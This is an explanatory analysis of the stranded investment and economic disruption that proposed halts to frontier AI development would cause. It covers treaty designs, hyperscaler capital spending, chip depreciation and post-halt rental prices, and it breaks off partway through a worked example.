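# Stranded investment and economic disruption from halting frontier AI development

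## What a halt would stop, and which costs count

A halt to frontier AI development would be a law or treaty that stops companies from building AI systems more capable than the ones they already have. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. No government has adopted such a halt, but several people have described what one might look like. An obvious economic objection is that it would destroy an enormous investment. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, David Krueger (2026), who favors a halt, puts that investment at several trillion dollars. How much of it a halt would destroy depends on what exactly stops and which losses one counts.

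### Training, inference and the companies behind them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training creates or improves the model. Computers run data through it, measure the errors, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this a huge number of times. Inference is running the finished model for users. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

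The same chips can train AI models and run them (inference), but training needs much faster connections between chips. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that chips must pool their results after each step of training, so tens of thousands of them have to work as one machine. This difference is why a law could forbid training and leave inference alone. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods, has a detailed plan for doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) notes that chips joined by slow cables could still run a model but could not practically train one.

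Each training run depends on several kinds of business. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic design and train the models. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle), own much of the computing capacity, using some themselves and renting out the rest. Smaller companies called neoclouds, usually heavily in debt, also rent out AI chips; CoreWeave is the best known. Nvidia designs most of the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Banks, bondholders and private credit funds lend against the buildings, the chips and the rental contracts.

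If a lab stops training, its landlord loses a tenant, the chipmaker loses an order and the lender loses some of its collateral. Each will report a loss, but adding those losses together would misstate the cost of a halt.

### Three kinds of halt

| Kind of halt | What stops | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | New training above a set size | Existing models, smaller training runs, new data centers and chips |
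| Construction freeze | The same, plus new AI data centers or advanced AI chips | Existing models, running on the hardware that already exists |
| Full shutdown | The same, plus large-scale inference | Ordinary computing and very small AI systems |

The MIRI draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, along with any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The cap is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI processor in 2025, would need two years to reach the cap. At the same rate, a data center with 100,000 H100s would reach it in under three hours, so the biggest clusters would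 have almost no legal training left to do.

They could still run models. Under the draft, existing models would stay legal, including those above the cap. Private ownership of data centers and chip manufacturing would also stay legal. The governing body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have 120 days to place it in a declared site open to inspectors.

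Two clauses could raise the costs. Where inspectors cannot verify how chips are being used, the operator must switch them off. The council in charge, initially the United States and China, may also limit yearly chip production to replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". The draft therefore starts as a training cap but could become something close to a construction freeze, or a shutdown at particular sites. Scher and colleagues considered a ban on all new AI chips but kept it only as a fallback, because it would lose the value of those chips in permitted uses.

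Other treaty proposals set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier plans, describes one with an upper limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That proposal reserves everything above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory, so the lower number would be the limit for private companies.

The best-known call for a halt is the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which drew tens of thousands of signatures before the end of that year. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. It sets no numerical threshold. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the definition of superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Any AI short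 of that would stay legal, and the organizers say they want more AI tools for health, energy and education. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Taken literally, the Statement might strand very little investment. But a law based on it would have to say which training runs are too risky to allow, and Scher and colleagues observe that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They use the size of the run as a proxy for risk. Any enforceable version of the Statement would probably do the same, so the Statement is in effect a cap on the size of training runs that doesn't specify the limit.

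American legislators have started to define what a halt would cover, though so far only in words. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold than the Statement does. Its definition covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has rules in place.

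The closest match to a construction freeze is the plan that Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, put forward with 26 co-authors in November 2026. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. Existing models would keep running, and the chip factories would keep some of their business. But the new chips are also meant to replace those already in use, so the owners of today's chips could lose more than under a simple freeze. Krueger says this is possible without "tanking the U.S. economy", though the economic effect would depend heavily on how quickly owners had to replace their chips.

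He thinks a moratorium on data centers alone is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026 (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*). Such a moratorium does not by itself stop anyone from training in existing data centers, so it amounts to the construction half of a freeze without the cap.

Krueger has also argued for something much closer to a full shutdown. His April 2026 essay, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, proposes getting rid of existing AI chips and the factories that make them, with government buyouts for the companies. People could still have phones and laptops, but large-scale AI services would end. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there may be less costly ways to stop the race, but that this cost was worth paying if necessary. The April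 and November plans would differ greatly in cost, so anyone estimating the cost of "Krueger's proposal" needs to specify which one.

The losses also depend on how long a halt lasts. The MIRI draft allows for decades, while the Sanders and Casar pause would end once a regulator is ready. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years. A ten-year halt is therefore as bad as a permanent one for a chip bought today, but a building or a power line may still be useful when the halt ends.

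### Four kinds of loss

The most direct loss from a halt would be the use of existing assets. A cluster that would have trained a new model would do less valuable work or sit idle. A stranded asset is one that loses much of its value early because law, technology or demand has changed.

Transfers, by contrast, move money from one party to another and destroy nothing. Many labs rent computing under take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. A lab with such a contract would keep paying for chips it no longer needed, and the chips' owner would receive every dollar the lab lost. Similarly, if many former training chips entered the rental market and rents fell, chip owners would lose money and renters would save it. Transfers cancel out in the world total, though a single country can come out ahead or behind. They still determine who loses money, and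 therefore who will oppose the law.

Adjustment costs come from moving people and equipment to other work. If an electrician loses a job on a data center site and takes three months to find another, the cost is three months of lost work plus any lasting drop in what the electrician can earn, not all the wages the data center would have paid.

A halt could also cause a financial crisis. If enough of the losses fall on companies that are deep in debt, some will default, and worried lenders may cut off credit to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. This damage would add to the other losses. Transfers matter here even though they add up to zero, because moving money from a fragile company to a sound one can trigger such a crisis.

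None of this includes the medicines, software or growth that better AI might have brought. Those forgone benefits belong in the argument over whether a halt is a good idea, together with the harms that better AI might have done. Scher and colleagues list lost AI capabilities separately from costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their own plan. The two categories overlap in places. A chip is valuable for training because of the models it will help to make, so its rental price already reflects some of the hoped-for benefit. A share price reflects more of it, since it includes expected profits from models that nobody has built yet. For chips and data centers, the sensible course is to count what someone would have paid to use the asset and leave out the wider benefits.

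### Why money already spent is not the loss

It is tempting to measure the cost of a halt by what companies have spent. But that money is gone whether or not a halt comes, and a law can only change what the assets do from now on. So the loss on any asset is:

loss = value in the forbidden use − value in the best permitted use

Both values mean future earnings after running costs, with a discount for earnings that arrive later.

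A hypothetical neocloud has just bought a cluster for $100 million, $80 million of it borrowed. Renting the cluster to labs for training would bring in earnings worth $120 million today. If a training cap takes effect, the best remaining option is to rent it out for inference, which is worth $70 million. The company loses $50 million. The purchase price doesn't affect this loss, which would be the same if the company had paid $60 million or $200 million.

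A halt can save money that has not yet been spent. A data center might have cost $600 million so far and need another $400 million. Once finished, it would be worth $950 million if training were allowed and $350 million if it were not. Before the halt, the half-built site was worth $550 million to its owner ($950 million less the $400 million still to pay). After the halt, finishing it makes no sense, because the owner would spend $400 million to get $350 million. If the owner can sell the land and equipment for $100 million, the loss is $450 million. That is less than the $600 million already spent, and the unspent $400 million is free for other projects.

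The three kinds of halt differ in the best use they still permit for the hardware. Under a training cap, that use is usually inference. Under a full shutdown, it might be little better than scrap, because the special features of AI processors "aren't that useful for other purposes", according to a Fortune (2025) article on what the chip industry would do if the AI boom fizzled out.

### Counting each loss once

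The neocloud's $50 million loss can be measured in several ways. Its accountants record a $30 million write-down, which lowers the cluster's recorded value from the $100 million it cost to the $70 million it can still earn. The shareholders owned a $120 million asset with an $80 million debt against it, so their stake was worth $40 million, and now it is worth nothing. The lender can recover only $70 million of its $80 million, so it loses $10 million. An analyst calculates that the company has forgone $50 million in future earnings.

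The halt has cost $50 million, although these figures add up to $130 million. The shareholders' $40 million and the lender's $10 million can be added because they are separate claims on the same cluster, and together they make up the full loss. The write-down and the forgone earnings are other measures of that same loss. Anyone who takes both lost market value and lost future profits from a forecast of share prices and adds them is double counting in the same way, on a much larger scale.

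A contract can shift the loss to another party without changing its size. If a lab had signed a take-or-pay deal for the cluster's whole life at the old price, the neocloud and its lender would lose nothing, provided the lab could pay. The lab would bear the $50 million loss, because it would be paying $120 million for something now worth $70 million.

When a hyperscaler cancels a $1 billion chip order, the chipmaker loses $1 billion in revenue, but it no longer has to pay to make the chips, and the hyperscaler keeps its $1 billion. The lost revenue therefore overstates the loss, even for the chipmaker.

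### Losses that would have come anyway

Only losses beyond those that would have happened anyway count as costs of a halt. This baseline problem is harder than the arithmetic so far because nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt.

The AI boom could fade without a halt. Fortune named chip bottlenecks, power shortages and public concern as barriers to mass adoption. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a June 2026 UBS research note in which 60% of surveyed companies were holding back their AI spending. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that demand for training collapses even without a halt, leaving inference as the best use of the neocloud's cluster. If it does collapse, the halt costs nothing, because the extra value of training has already gone. The expected cost of the halt is then two-thirds of $50 million,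 or about $33 million.

Political opposition may also block part of the build-out. According to Krueger, 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centers went against the industry in the November 2026 elections. If local voters would have stopped a data center anyway, its loss is not a cost of a national construction freeze.

Comparing share prices before and after a halt can overstate or understate the losses it causes. If governments act after a serious AI accident, AI shares would have dropped because of the accident alone, and the comparison would overstate the halt's effect. Investors may also see a halt coming and sell months before the law passes, in which case a count that begins on the day of the vote would leave out much of the fall.

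## How much has been invested, and how long it lasts

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the four companies that spend most on AI, publish their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, they spent $130.65 billion on data centers, 71% more than a year earlier, and they expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. Myers West gave these figures to a US Senate committee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*.

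Spending has sped up since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the companies' results each quarter, reports that the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That brought their total for the first nine months to over $515 billion. To meet their plans for the year, they would have to spend at least another $205 billion in the last three months.

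| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spent in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175-185 billion | $195-205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | about $45 billion |
| Meta | $115-135 billion | $135-145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| All four | over $640 billion | $720-740 billion | over $210 billion |

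Microsoft's third-quarter figure here is the total minus the other three. In October, Microsoft cut its plan for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, points out that the total for 2026 is nearly three times the level of two years ago. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024. He thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

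These totals are only a rough measure of investment in AI. Amazon's covers the whole company, and its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter. Much of the rest presumably went on warehouses and delivery. The table also leaves out many AI companies. Adding SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, brings planned spending for 2026 to as much as $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. That figure still excludes Oracle, the neoclouds and the Chinese companies. The research firm Gartner (2026) tries to count everyone, and its figure for 2026 is nearly $1 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *AI infrastructure spending*.

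### What one gigawatt costs

Engineers measure the size of a data center by the electric power it can draw. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A gigawatt of AI data center costs an estimated $50-60 billion to build and equip.

Alphabet, for example, reported that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which it expects to last seven to 40 years. The table applies that split to one gigawatt.

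| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Servers (including the AI chips) and networking | $33-39 billion | 6 years |
| Data center (building and its fixed equipment) | $18-21 billion | 7 to 40 years |

This is an approximation. Alphabet designs many of its own AI chips, so its costs may differ from those of a company that buys from Nvidia. It may also be paying now for buildings that it will fill with servers next year, which would make the buildings' share look too high. Its split doesn't separate the chips, a major part of the cost, from the rest of the server. The range of seven to 40 years is presumably so wide because it covers everything from cooling equipment, which wears out, to concrete shells.

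Spending on power is split between the data center's owner, which pays for the electrical equipment inside, and a utility, which usually owns the power plant and lines. The plant and lines can last for decades and serve other customers. Forecasts of data center spending often leave them out, so the full investment that depends on AI is larger than the hyperscalers report in their own accounts.

The amount a halt could strand falls as a site ages, and the servers lose value faster than the building. Suppose a site cost $55 billion, with $36 billion spent on servers that last six years and $19 billion on a building that lasts 25. Accountants usually spread an asset's cost evenly over its life (straight-line depreciation), so the servers lose $6 billion of recorded value each year and the building less than $1 billion. After three years, the servers are recorded at $18 billion and the building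 at about $17 billion, so nearly half the money at risk is in the building.

### Whether the chips really last six years

A chip can keep working long after it stops being worth running. If newer chips do the same work for much less money and electricity, customers will pay little for the old one, regardless of the useful life its owner's accountants assumed.

In April 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined how this could affect ten hyperscalers. Its staff first estimated how long the companies implicitly assumed their assets would last, by dividing each company's property and equipment by its yearly depreciation. The average was around seven years, but the staff warned that AI chips could be obsolete within two.

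They then asked what would happen to profits if the average life were really three years. Operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs and depreciation but before interest and tax, would fall by more than 9 percentage points. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. The ten companies own property and equipment worth 46% of their yearly revenue:

depreciation as a share of revenue = 46% ÷ average life in years

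Depreciation takes about 6.6% of revenue if assets last seven years and about 15.3%, or nearly 9 points more, if they last three. The IMF's figure is slightly higher, probably because "around seven" is rounded. Depreciation's share of revenue rises faster as asset lives get shorter. Cutting the average life from seven years to five adds less than 3 points, while cutting it from three to two adds another 7 or 8.

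A short equipment life does more harm to companies that own more equipment relative to their revenue. If the hyperscalers' property and equipment grew to equal a full year's revenue and lasted only three years, their combined operating profit would disappear. If they borrowed all the extra money needed to replace equipment that often, the IMF estimates that their debt would rise from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. The yearly cost of insuring that debt against default, currently between 0.2% and 1.6% of the amount insured depending on the company, would rise by about 0.6 percentage points. The IMF regards the lost profit and added debt as mainly a business risk, without major consequences for financial stability.

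Three years is a severe assumption for the average life of these assets. The seven-year average covers everything the companies own, including buildings, while the warning of a two-year life applies only to chips. In the $55 billion site above, all the servers would have to become worthless after two years to bring the average for the whole site down to about three. If they lasted four years, the average would be between five and six. The seven-year figure is also crude because it counts half-built data centers as property before they start to depreciate, which makes assets look longer-lived than they are when companies are building this fast.

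Short-lived chips make a halt cheaper, because a chip with one useful year left has little value to lose. If a chip's true life is shorter than the recorded one, the owner's accounts include value that is already gone. A halt would force the owner to acknowledge a loss that had already happened.

A halt could also change how long chips stay useful. Under a training cap, companies could keep making better chips, and old ones would go out of date much as they do now. If a construction freeze stopped the production of advanced chips, there would be no newer ones to replace existing chips, which might then stay useful until they broke.

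### Running, half-built and merely ordered

Some of this investment is already in use. Microsoft told investors that it added about a gigawatt of capacity in the first three months of 2026 and was on track to double its total capacity in two years. A halt would disrupt less at underused sites, and the IMF found that utilization varies between markets.

Other money has gone into sites that earn nothing yet. Hyperscalers may have to wait between two and seven years for a connection to the electricity grid, according to the IMF, and they are also short of workers. Even finished buildings take time to fill. Microsoft tracks the time between a chip's delivery and its first use, which it calls "dock-to-live" time, and had cut it by nearly 20% in its biggest regions since the start of the year. A hyperscaler's own spending also leaves out part of the cost of some sites. Meta, for example, is putting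 up 20% of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas and will start paying to lease them in 2028 and 2029. After a halt, the owners of half-built sites would have to decide whether finishing them was still worth the money, though a construction freeze could forbid them to finish.

The largest sums are for things that companies have ordered but not yet received. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed over $3 trillion to data centers, leases and energy, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July, Bloomberg counted nearly $2.4 trillion for the four companies other than Oracle. Alphabet's commitments had grown more than ninefold in a year and Meta's more than eightfold, according to a Chinese summary of the figures, 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*.

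The $3 trillion overstates what a halt would destroy. Alphabet's part includes $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that have not started, according to its quarterly filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). The purchases include chips and servers, but also electricity and video rights, which have little to do with training AI. Some of these companies' commitments run for decades. Where nobody has yet made the chips or poured the concrete, a halt would free the materials and labor for other uses. Anything Alphabet still had to pay under its contracts would be a transfer to its suppliers.

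Finally, some projects are planned but not under contract. A company that cancels one loses only what it has spent on design and permits, plus any profit it expected beyond the cost of building.

*The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending worldwide from 2025 through 2030. About $6 trillion of that falls in 2027 or later, which leaves around $500 billion for 2025 and $1 trillion for 2026. By a rough estimate, if companies buy evenly through each year and their assets last seven years on average, about $1.3 trillion of value will remain on their books at the end of 2026. If the assets last only three years, about $1.1 trillion will remain.

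This figure includes half-built sites but leaves out anything from before 2025. It is a limit only on write-downs, and the true loss could be higher or lower. It still gives a sense of scale, and the several trillion dollars Krueger mentions must include a good deal of old equipment or things not yet built.

The total is rising fast. If companies spend another $1 trillion in 2027, the seven-year estimate will reach about $2 trillion by the end of that year. Waiting a year to impose a halt would therefore put roughly $700 billion more at risk, after subtracting a year's depreciation on everything already built.

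### Write-downs without a halt

Some of that value may disappear even without a ban. Gartner estimated in October 2026 that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030 if companies keep spending at their current pace. The estimate reflects its analysts' expectation that AI will earn too little.

Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and to earn a 12% return, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026). Gartner forecasts that their data centers will account for at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue, leaving a gap of $4.9 trillion. Gartner doesn't expect the owners to reach a 12% return before the end of 2032, by which time more than $4 trillion of assets could be at risk.

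The size of the gap depends heavily on how much of customers' spending on AI reaches the owners of the hardware. According to Hong, Gartner puts this share at no more than 30%, because many of the companies selling AI models and software own little hardware. If the owners' $3.6 trillion is 30%, total AI revenue over the period must be about $12 trillion. (Hong gives a total of $4.4 trillion "by 2030", which presumably refers to that year alone.) If the owners received half of the $12 trillion, the gap would shrink from $4.9 trillion to $2.5 trillion. AI labs spend heavily on renting computing power, so how Gartner counts those rents could change the result a great deal.

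The 12% return is also a high bar. An investment that earns 5% falls short of it, but its owners don't necessarily have to write it down. Under US accounting rules, a company generally writes down equipment it is still using only when the cash it expects the equipment to bring in, with no discount for delay, is less than the equipment's recorded value. Chips bought in 2030 will also still be earning money in 2031 and 2032, so Gartner overstates the gap if it charges their full cost against revenue through 2030. The $3.5 trillion "exposed to write-downs" is best read as a warning about how much could go wrong, not a forecast of losses.

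The companies are far more optimistic. Amazon told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet reported a backlog of $567.7 billion in revenue from signed contracts. But spending has begun to exceed the cash coming in. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121% of the cash its business generated. Of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez looked at, only Microsoft generated more cash than it invested.

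The neoclouds have less room for error because they have no search engine or online store to fall back on. Gartner expects yearly spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. It says this growth is too slow for most providers to recover their investment before a new generation of chips replaces the current one. It predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. Some would presumably be bought, and their data centers could keep running.

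If Gartner is even partly right, companies could blame a halt for losses they would have suffered anyway. For example, a cluster might have a recorded value of $100 million but, because AI revenue is disappointing, be on course to earn only $60 million even without a halt. If a training cap then reduces this to $45 million, the owner writes off $55 million in the month the law takes effect, but the halt caused only $15 million of that loss.

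Subtracting Gartner's $3.5 trillion from the cost of a halt would be just as wrong. By Gartner's figures, companies will have spent only about $1.5 trillion in 2025 and 2026 together, so at least $2 trillion of the exposure must come from future purchases, unless much older equipment is also at risk. A construction freeze in early 2027 would stop many of those purchases, and a training cap would probably discourage some. If Gartner is right that those purchases would have been bad investments, part of the money saved would be a gain to set against the losses on what already exists.

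## What chips and data centers would be worth after a halt

After a halt, a cluster's value would depend on how much its owner could charge for its use and for how many more years. A training cap would probably lower the rental price, but a construction freeze could extend the cluster's useful life. For some owners, the income from those extra years might exceed the income lost to lower prices.

A training cap would free up the chips that labs use for large training runs. The chips' owners would offer them for inference, and the added supply would push rents down. AI services would then cost less to run, so customers would use more of them. Rents would stop falling once customers had taken up the spare capacity. How far they fell would depend on how many chips the cap freed and how strongly customers responded to lower prices.

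### How much computing goes to training

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and R&D, which covers both research and training. R&D had a larger share in 2024, about 69%, when Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing in 2025, and its reported profit margin implies about $2.7 billion for inference, which makes the R&D share about 60%.

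Frontier labs use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equal to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. Its central estimates for the five biggest labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division) total about 6.1 million, or 38%. If those labs devote 50-60% of their computing to R&D, that R&D uses roughly a fifth of the world total. Much of the rest goes to uses such as choosing which posts and ads people see on Instagram, which a cap on frontier training would mostly not affect. A low cap would also restrict some smaller developers that train models, so a quarter is a reasonable working figure for the share of capacity a cap would free.

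Chip vendor Positron AI gives a similar figure, saying that inference accounts for two-thirds of AI workloads, according to *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026). Positron sells inference servers, so it has a reason to make inference look important.

The figure of a quarter could be too high, because most R&D computing doesn't go to the big training runs that a cap would forbid. Epoch AI found that the final runs behind released models were a small share of R&D spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went largely to experiments, many of them presumably small enough to stay legal. But labs run many of those experiments to prepare for a big run, and would have much less reason to pay for them if the big run were illegal.

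That figure could also be too low by the time of a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the world, so their share is rising. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed a shift from inference back to training as AI systems get closer to improving themselves. If that happens, a later halt would free a larger share of a larger stock of chips.

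### How far rents would fall

A simple model links the freed capacity to the fall in rents. Let *s* be the share of chips that a cap frees. Let *e*, the price elasticity of demand, measure how strongly customers respond: if *e* is 2, a 1% drop in rents leads them to use about 2% more computing. If the total number of chips stays the same and all of them end up running inference, then:

new rent = old rent × (1 − *s*)^(1/*e*)

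| Share of chips freed | Fall in rents if *e* = 0.5 | Fall in rents if *e* = 1 | Fall in rents if *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28% | 15% | 8% |
| 25% | 44% | 25% | 13% |
| 40% | 64% | 40% | 23% |

The value of *e* matters as much as the size of the glut, but nobody has measured it well. The nearest thing to evidence is the price of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that AI companies bill for. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to models from dozens of companies. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows that paid use grew 52-fold from early January to late November 2026, while the average price per token fell 84%. If lower prices had caused all of that growth, *e* would be about 2.2. From October to November alone, paid use rose 79% and the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell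 in November* (2026). The same calculation for that month puts *e* at about 1.2.

When *e* is above 1, customers spend more in total as the price falls, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls AI computing a classic case. But both estimates of *e* are probably too high. Software agents, which call a model repeatedly to finish one task, went from 19% of OpenRouter's tokens to 79% in a year, partly because models got better at that kind of work. Much of what agents send is text the model has already processed, which costs far less than new text. Customers also switched to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. So the average price fell partly because customers were buying something different, and use grew partly for reasons unrelated to price.

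Rent is also only part of the price customers pay. Anthropic's inference computing cost about 60% of its revenue in 2025. If the rest of the price stayed the same, a 10% drop in rents would lower Anthropic's prices by 6%. An *e* of 1.2 for tokens would then mean an *e* of about 0.7 for chips, and freeing a quarter of the world's chips would cut rents by about a third.

Past swings in rents give a rough check on estimates of what chips would be worth after a halt. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports that the rent for an H100 fell by up to 64%, from $8 an hour to between $2.85 and $3.50, as more than 300 providers entered the market. But $8 was probably never a typical price. An index that Crosley also cites fell only 23%, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025.

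H100 rents then began to rise, and by spring 2026 they were up 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Epoch AI puts the increase at about 30% and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. If a training cap only reversed that increase, rents would fall by 23-29%. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Loss estimates based on advertised prices would therefore start from a price almost 30% too high.

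A 40% fall in rents is therefore a pessimistic but believable assumption, though the fall might not last. Moving a quarter of all chips to inference would increase inference capacity by a third. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate it grows by a third about every three months. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If that continued after a cap, customers might be using all the freed chips within months.

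The 2026 chip shortage might not continue after a halt. SemiAnalysis attributes it largely to the popularity of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus and its coding tool, along with better open models. A training cap would stop most improvements of that kind. SemiAnalysis also counts investor funding as a source of chip demand, and investors might give less to a lab that can't build its next model.

Customers are still putting today's models to use. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business purposes, and that labs would do better to move computing from training to inference, "which is where the revenue is in any case". They were writing about local opposition to data centers, but the argument applies at least as well to a training cap. They also warn that companies are becoming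 more careful about AI spending. Goldman Sachs, for example, has barred employees who aren't engineers from using advanced AI tools.

Even if demand fell short of expectations, rents could not stay depressed indefinitely under a training cap. Companies buy new chips only if they expect the rent to cover the cost. While rents were too low, they would cancel or postpone orders, old chips would wear out, and the glut would shrink. Chipmakers would suffer more in the meantime, but owners of existing chips would recover some of their losses.

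### Why old chips might last longer

Chips are improving especially fast at running agents, which now use most of OpenRouter's tokens. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips are presumably better at agents' work than their raw speed suggests, so older ones fall behind faster.

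A construction freeze that covered chips would remove this competition. Even a training cap might help old chips hold their value a little, because new models often need more memory than old chips have. If models stopped growing, an old chip could keep running the best ones available.

The 2026 shortage offers a partial test, because it made newer chips hard to get without stopping their production. The H100 dates from 2022, yet its rent rose in 2026. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, follows advertised rents for three generations of chips. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 through 2023 went from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour. For older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Scarcity seems to have protected fairly recent chips but not the oldest ones. (The figures are rough, because the mix of chips and providers changes from month to month.)

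Electricity costs are unlikely to force old chips out of use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power draw of an H100, including its share of the server and related equipment, at about 1.45 kilowatts. If cooling adds 30% and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering the chip costs about 15 cents an hour, compared with $2.74 in rent. If the rent fell by 40%, it would still be $1.64 an hour, more than ten times the cost of electricity.

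When grid connections are scarce, data center owners have a reason to replace chips that still work. By Epoch AI's figures, one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s but uses only 1.4 times as much electricity as a single H100. An owner with a fixed supply of power can therefore get about 75% more computing by replacing working H100s with GB200s. A freeze on new chips would remove that reason to retire the old ones.

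The chips' value after a halt would also depend on whether they physically survive. Heavy AI work makes them deteriorate quickly, according to Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton technology policy researcher cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. In Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 model (2024), faulty chips or chip memory caused 220 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, which comes to about 9% of the chips per year. Some of those chips were probably repairable, and inference may be gentler on hardware than training. Companies also still rent out the chips in Sarı's oldest group, models from before 2020. At least some AI chips evidently last seven years, though rental listings can't show how many have failed.

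### A worked illustration

The following example is hypothetical. A campus has chips worth $24 billion with four years of useful life left. At a discount rate of 10% a year, their value follows from their yearly earnings after running costs:

value = yearly earnings × [1 − 1.10^(−years)] ÷ 0.10

For four years, the part after the multiplication sign comes to 3.17. The $24 billion therefore corresponds to earnings of $7.57 billion a year.

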